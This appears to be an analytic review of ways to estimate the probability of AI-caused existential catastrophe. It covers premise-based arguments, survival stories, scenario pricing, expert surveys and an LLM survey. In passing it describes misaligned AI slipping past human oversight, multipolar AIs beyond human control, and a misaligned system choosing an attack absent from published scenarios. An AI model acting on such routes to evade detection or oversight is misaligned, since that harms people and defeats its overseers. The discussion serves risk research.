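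Arguments with more premises tend to produce lower estimates, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. As a check, Carlsmith condensed his argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which give 4.6%. He admits that this does little to remove the bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. Shortening an argument can also hide how many things have to go wrong. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the six premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

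### Multiplying the failures of survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), describe four ways in which humanity might avoid destruction by AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
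- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare these to four biased coins. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity has to flip the second, and so on, and only four tails in a row mean destruction. Writing T, C, A and O for the four stories,

P(destruction) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail).

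"Destruction" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and AI dominance so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The period is a few thousand years, long enough for small yearly risks of oversight failing to add up. For oversight to have a 90% chance of lasting 2,000 years, its yearly risk of failure would have to be below about 1 in 19,000.

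Cappelen and colleagues argue that every story faces serious difficulties. For instance, companies and countries are racing to develop AI, so a lasting ban would need nearly all of them to agree. They calculate what several imaginary estimators would conclude, rather than deriving probabilities from these difficulties. Each percentage for a story assumes that the stories to its left have failed.

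| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the pessimist's chance, and their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to survival. Smaller differences also compound. Someone who gives every story a 60% chance gets a 2.6% chance of destruction, while someone who gives every story 40% gets 13%, so a difference that two reasonable people might consider minor for each story becomes a factor of five. If an estimator can only say that each story has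 a chance between 5% and 25%, the chance of destruction could be anywhere from 32% to 81%. The paper gives 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give survival by alignment or oversight more than 75% to get below 5%, which they consider a strong view. It is weaker than it sounds, because giving alignment and oversight 50% each already makes 75% for the pair. Giving all four stories 53% would put the chance of destruction just under 5%. The model makes an estimate of 0.01% very hard to defend, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 4% from 6%.

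### An upper bound and a lower bound

Leonard Dung compares the two methods in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), a commentary on the survival-story paper. If all of Carlsmith's premises hold, there is a catastrophe, but one can also happen in other ways, so multiplying the premises' probabilities gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. AI can destroy humanity only if all four survival stories fail, but humanity could still survive in some other way, so multiplying the stories' probabilities of failure gives an upper bound.

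Dung's example of a neglected survival story is a "multipolar" one, with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned. Humans can no longer monitor or disable them, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Something similar may explain why no human has destroyed humanity so far. No individual has the power, and people who would like to do it find it hard to cooperate in large groups. Cappelen and colleagues counted multipolar cases as a kind of oversight. Dung replies that if an estimator did not have these cases in mind when choosing a probability for oversight, the probability is too low, even if the definition of oversight covers them.

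Dung gives the same answer to anyone who would complete the list by adding "humanity survives in some other way", arguing that nobody can estimate the probability of such an entry without some idea of what it contains. Kate Vredenburgh, another commentator, is more favourable to the method and thinks that starting from survival helps us partition the ways something could save humanity. Dung is right that naming a category doesn't tell us its probability, but we can sometimes estimate that probability without knowing what the category contains. The record of reactor studies lets us roughly estimate the probability of omitted accidents without identifying them. We have no comparable record of how often humanity has survived new technologies for reasons that nobody had listed.

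His solution is to use both methods and report the range between them. (Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability, has a similar pair of quantities called belief and plausibility.) Adding more paths to catastrophe raises the lower bound. Suppose Carlsmith's path has a probability of 5.1%, and deliberate misuse has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe if power-seeking AI does not. The lower bound is then

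5.1% + 94.9% × 3% = 8.0%.

Omitting stories cannot invalidate either bound, but overestimating the listed probabilities can. If each of Carlsmith's six figures is ten percentage points too high, the true probability of his path is 1.6%, and 5.1% is a valid lower bound only if other paths contribute at least 3.5 points. Similarly, if the moderate optimist should have given each story 40% instead of 50%, the probability that all four fail is 13%. For 6.25% to remain an upper bound, humanity would then have to survive through some unlisted story in more than half of the cases where the listed ones fail.

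Dung suggests using the two bounds to test each other, since at least one must be wrong if the lower bound is higher than the upper. Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% conflicts with the moderate optimist's 6.25%. The difference in dates does not remove the conflict, because a catastrophe by 2070 is also a catastrophe within a few thousand years. A difference in definitions might remove it, because Carlsmith's "disempowerment" could include futures in which AI rules but leaves people free to run their own lives, which Cappelen and colleagues count as survival. The conflict would be most useful to a single estimator who accepted both figures, because they would have to find which one was wrong. Finding no conflict is much less informative, since a lower bound of 5% and an upper bound of 66% are consistent but allow any probability between them.

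### The guest who might not come

In a published reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their model gives an upper bound, and they are happy to add multipolar outcomes as a fifth story. But they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. There could always be a reason not on the list, so the estimate is strictly an upper bound on the chance that the friend comes. In practice it is fairly reliable, because we understand why people miss parties.

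The analogy depends on how good the two lists are. Most hosts have seen dozens of guests fail to turn up and have heard their excuses, so they can check their list against experience. The list of survival stories comes from reasoning alone, because nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI, and it grew from four to five in the first published exchange about it. Such reasoning can go wrong. Carlsmith expects that in 1950, for example, he would have predicted more proliferation and more use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than has happened.

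The two plateau stories are broad enough to cover most of the reasons why extremely powerful AI might never appear. The authors also considered several odd cases, including repeated good luck, humans merging with AI, and rescue by God or aliens, and treated most of them as special cases of alignment or oversight. An important omission is more likely to concern a world in which powerful AI exists and wants to destroy us, because we have the least experience of such a world.

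Cappelen and colleagues leave it to the reader to work out how an "other survival stories" entry would change the estimated chance of destruction. If an unlisted story has a chance r of saving humanity when the four listed ones have failed, we multiply the chance of destruction by 1 − r.

| Estimator | Four stories | With a fifth, r = 10% | With a fifth, r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.005% |
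| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 47.9% | 43.1% | 23.9% |
| Pessimist | 65.6% | 59.0% | 32.8% |

The paper correctly concludes that this does not vindicate the strong optimist, because the unnamed story would have to work 99.8% of the time to bring the moderate optimist's 6.25% down to 0.01%.

Their defence of the list is less convincing. They say their stories cover most of the main ways humanity could plausibly survive, but this can be true even if the estimate of destruction is far too high. For the moderate optimist with r = 50%, the probability of survival is 96.9%, and the unnamed story accounts for only 3.1 points of that. The listed stories therefore account for about 97% of the probability of survival, yet the original estimate of destruction was twice what it should have been.

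The party estimate is safer because friends usually come. Suppose the listed reasons give a 20% chance of staying away, and unlisted reasons account for 3% of absences. The chance that the friend comes falls only from 80% to 79.4%. A host would have the moderate optimist's problem if the friend had so many reasons to stay away that the chance of their coming was only 6%. A small gap in the list could then halve that chance or eliminate it. An estimator who is more optimistic about survival therefore needs a more complete list.

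### Layers that depend on each other

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the four stories are less separate than they look. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably have to use AI to oversee it, and this works only if the AI doing the overseeing is aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into a kind that relies on aligned AI and a kind that does not. If alignment has failed, only the second kind is left. An estimator who had no idea about any of the stories and gave each of them 50% should now halve the chance of oversight to 25%. The chance of destruction becomes

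0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%,

which is half as much again as 6.25%. If oversight could also consist of a ban on research, there are three kinds, two of which have already failed, and the answer is 10.4%.

These figures depend on the principle of indifference, which Grossi admits is controversial, and they aren't quite consistent. If oversight by AI works exactly when alignment succeeds, it should have the same 50% chance as alignment, not 25%. An estimator who chose 50% for oversight after imagining that alignment had failed also has no reason to halve it. Grossi's point is fair against anyone who wrote down 50% four times without imagining those failures.

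A hidden common cause can have a much larger effect. Suppose some unknown fact about AI is as likely to be true as false, and each story has a 90% chance of working if the fact is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The chance that all four stories fail is then 0.01% if the fact is true and 65.6% if it is false, which averages to about 33%. Multiplying the 50% chance that each story fails on its own would give only 6.25%. That is too low because each failure is evidence that the fact is false, which makes the remaining stories less likely to work. Once technical plateau has failed, cultural plateau has an 18% chance of working. If that fails too, alignment has a chance of about 11%, and if alignment also fails, oversight has a chance of about 10%.

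Carlsmith warns of the same mistake in his own argument. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the premises as less connected than they are. This mistake makes his lower bound too low but still valid, whereas in the survival model it makes the upper bound too low, so that bound may no longer be valid.

Grossi also discusses two kinds of uncertainty that the model does not represent. One is option uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what an action will lead to. Suppose an accident persuades governments to try to stop AI research and funding dries up, but a powerful system appears anyway, mostly by improving itself. Oversight methods would then be out of date, and the system might regard humanity as a threat because people tried to prevent its existence. Grossi suggests that something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents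 cut off the research that might have produced safer reactors.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose technical plateau has a 50% chance, and so do alignment and oversight if nobody attempts a ban. Without an attempt, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. An attempt with a 50% chance of success seems to halve this. But if a failed attempt reduces alignment and oversight to 30% each, the chance of destruction is

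0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 12.25%,

so the attempt achieves almost nothing. If it had only a 20% chance of success, it would raise the risk to 19.6%. The formula can handle such cases, but the estimator has to imagine that people tried to ban the research and failed, which is different from imagining that there is no ban. Cappelen and colleagues describe an effect in the other direction. In their scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody then sees a reason for a ban, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They also note that for choosing a strategy, the probability of doom given that strategy may be more relevant than the overall figure.

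State-space uncertainty is another name for the problem of the remainder, and Grossi shows how arbitrary the result can be. Adding a catch-all story with a 50% chance halves the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four stories, each with a 50% chance, the result is 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is probably no sensible basis for giving the chance of destruction either a number or a range without some assumption about the catch-all. His claim about the range seems too strong, because if the probabilities for the four listed stories are right, the answer lies between 0 and 6.25% whatever the catch-all contains. His further point, that an unknown story may interact with the known ones, is harder to answer, because learning about it could then change the probabilities we gave the listed stories.

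### Pricing imagined catastrophes

If too few people have described too few scenarios, an obvious response is to describe more. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) makes a modest case for this. It argues that tracing the causal paths from hazards to harms can reduce uncertainty, although knowledge of AI as developers now build it will probably remain incomplete.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose continually describing AI catastrophe scenarios and having underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate each one. The precedent is a US terrorism insurance programme, which requires insurers to price attacks that have never happened. One scenario specifies a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive caesium in it and the direction of the wind. The insurers then estimate their losses from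 damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that nobody has imagined, those that someone has imagined but nobody has observed, and those that have happened. In each round of their method, an agency writes a detailed scenario, which moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with those for observed events, publishes the result and starts another round. The agency should continue as long as the expected benefit of the next scenario exceeds its cost.

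The estimate is the sum of the expected yearly losses from every observed and imagined kind of event. Each expected loss is the event's yearly rate multiplied by its mean loss. Suppose there have been two AI disasters in ten years, costing $3 billion on average. At 0.2 disasters a year, they contribute 0.2 × $3 billion, or $0.6 billion a year. The underwriters estimate that one imagined event would cost $400 billion and happen once in 200 years, and that another would cost $1,000 billion and happen once in 1,000 years. These contribute $2 billion and $1 billion a year, bringing the total to $3.6 billion. An analyst who looked only at history would report $0.6 billion, and one who also casually noticed a quarter of the imagined risk would report $1.35 billion.

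Carpenter and colleagues call the $2.25 billion shortfall the second analyst's bias, but they measure it against their own estimate, not the truth. Both analysts leave out the unimagined events. The comparison also assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, although no catastrophe has been observed to check them against. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios, but it can be worse, because every scenario adds to the total. Suppose a team writes 100 scenarios, and the underwriters estimate that each occurs once in 1,000 years when the true rate is once in 100,000. The estimated total is then one catastrophe every 10 years, against a true rate of one every 1,000, so someone who ignored all 100 scenarios would be much closer.

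Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters is meant as a safeguard, so that the underwriters can approach a frightening story sceptically and give it a rate near zero. This should help if the underwriters have relevant experience, but while they have plenty with car bombs and buildings, they have hardly any with AI systems that seek power.

The model assumes that catastrophes arrive independently and at a constant rate, like accidents in ordinary insurance. Carpenter and colleagues concede that real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness, and that one failure can set off others. A more unusual problem is that a misaligned AI system might read the published scenarios and choose something not among them. The researchers suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although secrecy makes it harder for experts to share and correct them.

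The model also requires the mean loss to be finite, and human extinction has no obvious price. To estimate a probability instead, one can leave out the money and add up the rates of the scenarios that end in the specified catastrophe. If the total is once in 1,000 years, the chance over ten years is about 1%. Like Dung's, this lower bound is valid if the listed probabilities are not too high.

### Scenarios that can be listed

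These methods borrow from industries where engineers can specify most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this condition does not hold for the most advanced AI, which has general abilities and operates in open-ended settings. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they list coverage of the possible risks among the field's open questions. One approach they describe tries to search more systematically by starting from a fixed set of categories instead of popular scenarios. Assessors consider a system's capabilities, knowledge, access and the areas of life it could affect, and ask what could go wrong with each. They work forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. This should catch some omissions, but the categories could still be incomplete.

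Cybercrime is an easier subject, and it shows what scenario models can do under better conditions. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine types of attack. They break each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The yearly damage from one type of attack is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

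For example, 100 groups each making 5 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $3 million of damage per success, would cause an expected $30 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by 30%, these moderate increases would also compound, bringing the expected damage to about $86 million a year.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the factors without AI, using threat intelligence and past cases. For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI with a given score on two tests of hacking ability. The experts discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other types of attack, the estimates came from language models simulating experts. Their probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower. In seven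 of the nine risk models, AI as capable as the best systems at the time increased the total risk.

Even so, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their nine scenarios are a representative selection, so the totals do not cover all cybercrime. But thousands of similar attacks happen every year and people investigate many of them, so someone would probably notice if a common type were missing. Analysts can also check the estimates for attacks without AI against real losses. They cannot check a list of routes to extinction in either way.

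Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation to combine the estimates. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to show how widely the result varies. The same technique works on survival stories, but the result depends on whether errors in the estimates are correlated. For the estimator who gives each of the four stories a chance between 5% and 25%, the middle 90% of results run from about 41% to 65% if the computer draws the chances independently, with every value in the range equally likely. They run from 33% to 78% if the same cause makes the estimator equally wrong about all four stories. Carlsmith noticed this problem when he tried sampling from ranges for his own premises. The simulation gave a narrower range than 1% to 40%, but it missed some of the correlations.

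## What people and language models say when asked for a number

Estimators who multiply the probabilities of steps to catastrophe, or of survival stories, usually get those probabilities by asking people. Psychologists have studied how people answer such questions since the 1970s, and found that they barely notice what a list leaves out. This is a problem for anyone relying on people to estimate the probability of the unlisted possibilities.

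### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people judge a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". College students had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimate how many each branch had caused. Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the named branches missing. They were told that the categories shown probably didn't cover all possibilities.

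If these groups had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added to "other" everything that the first group gave to those branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, along with those for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience.

| Who answered, and what was missing | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the pruned diagram | Consistent answer | Share of the missing probability that reached "other" |
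|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

People gave the rest of the probability to the branches they could still see. Students who saw the first pruned diagram blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% for those who saw the full one. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved more than twice as much probability to "other" on the same diagram, but that category was still only half as large as it should have been. Only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a later experiment with the same pattern. People who knew more about the subject were less biased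 but still didn't adjust fully.

Nobody compared these answers with repair records, so "consistent answer" only means the one that agrees with the group who saw everything. It may also be reasonable to trust that whoever drew a diagram included the main causes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) calls this explanation credibility and tests it against two others: that the missing causes don't come to mind, and that it is unclear which causes belong under "other". Credibility cannot justify the answers of estimators who wrote the list themselves.

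The students' answers had to add up to 100, so leaving out some causes made the others look more important. The total probability of catastrophe is not fixed, so overlooking a route to catastrophe can make it look less likely. Similarly, in a second study, people who saw a pruned diagram thought the car less likely to fail at all.

### What more detail does

The way we divide the possibilities also affects the answers, so describing more of them may not correct this neglect. In *Fault trees*, people judged a branch more important when the diagram showed it as two branches. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains such results by supposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Unpacking" a hypothesis into its components raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers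 it. By this account, someone who has just read a list of ways AI could kill everyone will give a higher probability of extinction than someone who has just read four survival stories, even if both already knew everything they read.

Later experiments did not always find this effect. Wisniewski and colleagues found no evidence that unpacking a category raises its judged probability, and found that unpacking it into untypical examples lowers that probability. This may be because people interpret a category through its typical members, so an untypical example draws their attention to unlikely cases. Asking about "a catastrophe caused by a hijacked weather satellite or by AI in any other way" might therefore get a lower answer than asking about "a catastrophe caused by AI". An estimator can't assume that a longer list will raise the answer, let alone by the right amount.

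Publicity can change answers too. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. Their example is genetic engineering in the 1970s, when scientists raised some hypothetical dangers and soon regretted it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic set off by a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. A survey taken that week might well have produced higher figures than one taken the week before, with no new evidence about AI itself.

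### What experts and forecasters answer

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The tournament included both experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants forecast dozens of outcomes, explained their reasons, and could earn bonuses for persuading others.

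In a forecasting tournament, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who report these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider the tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind.

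Months of argument changed few minds. Some participants later blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback. Who took part may also explain some of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

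A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The most and least worried participants also disagreed surprisingly little about 45 shorter-term indicators, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that events will soon settle the matter. Suppose one person gives a dangerous future 12% and another gives it 0.1%, but they agree on how likely some event in 2030 is if that future is coming and how likely it is if not. If they also agree on the event's overall probability, they must think it equally likely in both cases, so observing it would change neither person's estimate.

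The format of the question can matter far more than who answers it. In a survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. The odds question came with examples of very rare events, which may have caused some of the drop. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which is plausible, but even a thousandth of the effect would be a factor of 1,000, much larger than the factor of eight between the tournament's two medians.

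In work published in 2025, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group. They asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at least one researcher in twenty answered 0%. Taken literally, that answer means that no evidence could change their minds, but they probably meant "very small".

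Other researchers in the same survey were asked a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was higher, at 10%, although the narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one. Tversky and Koehler's theory would lead us to expect this, since naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June to estimate the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate estimates depending on how fast AI progresses by 2030. The median estimate was 2% if AI remains merely a capable assistant, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These conditional estimates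 will stay useful as people learn which condition holds. They don't directly show how much danger slowing AI down would avert, though, because a world where progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one where governments made it slow.

To combine the two answers into one estimate, we also need the probability of each kind of progress. According to a correction under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the 23% given for rapid progress in the panel's first report is a prediction of the share of the panel that would say in 2030 that AI had followed the rapid scenario. The original wording made it look like the probability of rapid progress, and the institute changed it. The two can differ considerably. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would say so, the average prediction would be 23%, but the probability that most of the panel would say so would be zero.

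Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, dividing the risks of AI into 24 kinds. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of these kinds at least a 10% chance each of catastrophic outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" here meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least

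1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

If the 24 kinds all tended to occur together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 10%. The other panel answered a single question about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Its median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The panels and definitions differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unpacking, but an analyst who simply added up the chances of the 24 kinds would get a far higher estimate than one who asked a single question.

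A median also doesn't show how unsure each person is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) is an earlier paper from the same panel as the 2% and 10% figures. In it, roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half came from disagreement between experts.

### 241 language models

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the researcher survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from no reasoning to maximum effort. Each answer included a probability, a 90% interval for it, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

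The models' median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human answers varied five times as much. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of cases.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers | extinction or severe disempowerment | none | 5% |
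| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | extinction or severe disempowerment | none | 10% |

The agreement among the 241 sources is weaker evidence than it would be if each had examined the question separately. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which may include the survey question and its published answers, and their developers use similar methods to shape what they say. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the models' position is unlikely to be an independent judgement and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written.

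We can see how much this matters from a standard formula in statistics. If the errors of n sources have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent sources would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, the models are equivalent to about 2 independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 10. Nobody can measure the correlation here, because that would require knowing the true answer, and averaging does not reduce an error that every model shares.

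Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion. The models' answers are evidence about the risk only if a different risk would probably have led to different answers. If people would have written much the same things about AI whether it was safe or dangerous, and the models repeat what people wrote, then the models are equally likely to answer "about 10%" in either case, and their answers shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

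Some of the results are harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper ends of the intervals. Newer models agreed more closely without giving higher estimates. Kauk considers the possibility that capable models' estimates reflect information about their own abilities, but points out that newer models may just share more training data. Training a model without published estimates would be a good test. Until then, an estimator who has already counted the human surveys should give the 241 models almost no additional weight. The same caution applies to language models used in place of experts, as in most of the cybercrime estimates by Murray and colleagues.

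### Whether such numbers have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are far too unreliable to guide public policy. They don't object to forecasting as research, but they think a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification, and that a probability alone isn't one. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

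An inductive estimate needs a reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will lose control of superintelligent AI.

A deductive estimate uses a theory of how the event would come about. We have such a theory for asteroids: astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help establish how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The future of AI depends on technical progress and on governments, and we have no comparable theory of either. Carlsmith's premises and the survival stories have the form of a deductive estimate, but someone still has to guess the numbers that go into them.

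The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates small risks. They imagine a forecaster F who always reports the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score. For the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, each would need around a trillion.

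To see why, let ε be G's lowest forecast, here 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the events have true probabilities below ε, and F's average advantage in log score on those events is about ε. Over all events, the advantage is therefore about ε², or 0.0001. Chance variation in an average score shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of forecasts, so F's advantage becomes visible only when 1/√N is about as small as ε². That requires about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million.

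This calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. F then needs only about 100,000 questions, of which only the 1,000 or so with a true probability below 1% can separate the two. Large overestimates are even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that result had a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if their estimates were right. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling such overestimation empirically undetectable.

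Their conclusion still holds for another reason they give. Nobody has 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, and a forecaster who excels at predicting elections and ceasefires may have no special skill at judging an unprecedented event. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the same point about superforecasters, whose good calibration comes from short-term questions with many precedents and a chance to correct mistakes.

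Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and stating a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. Their argument about scoring is less convincing. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster does best to choose the high end of their range. They say more precisely in a footnote that the forecaster should report the average, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should say 5.05%. This answer isn't inflated, because the rules of probability require it for a single event.

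Combining forecasts won't correct a bias that the forecasters share, and published medians can make that bias worse. Some tournaments reward people for predicting what other participants will say, because waiting until 2100 for the result is impractical. The safest strategy there may be to start from the last published median and adjust it slightly. The range of estimates would then narrow without any new evidence. Something similar may already have happened with the language models.

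### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to use any estimate still has to decide what to do. Suppose that delaying a powerful new system would cost 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and the delay would reduce the probability of catastrophe, p, by a fifth of its value. The delay is worth its cost if

p × 1/5 × 1,000 > 1,

which means if p is above 0.5%. If a government accepts these costs and rejects the delay, it is acting as though p were below 0.5%, whether or not it ever states a number. But it needs to know only which side of 0.5% the risk is on, which is less demanding than a precise estimate. The two medians from the tournament, 3% and 0.38%, disagree about this. If the threshold were 0.1%, they would both favour the delay, and the disagreement would not matter.

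Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations of this kind because some people treat the harm from extinction as almost unlimited. If a catastrophe did 10 million units of harm, the threshold would fall to 1 in 2 million, and hardly anyone could be confident that the risk was lower than that. They recommend policies that help across a wide range of risks, even if the risk from AI is negligible. This is sensible where such policies exist, but some choices involve a real trade-off. They also reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, which seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof, but that principle is not evidence about how large the risk is.

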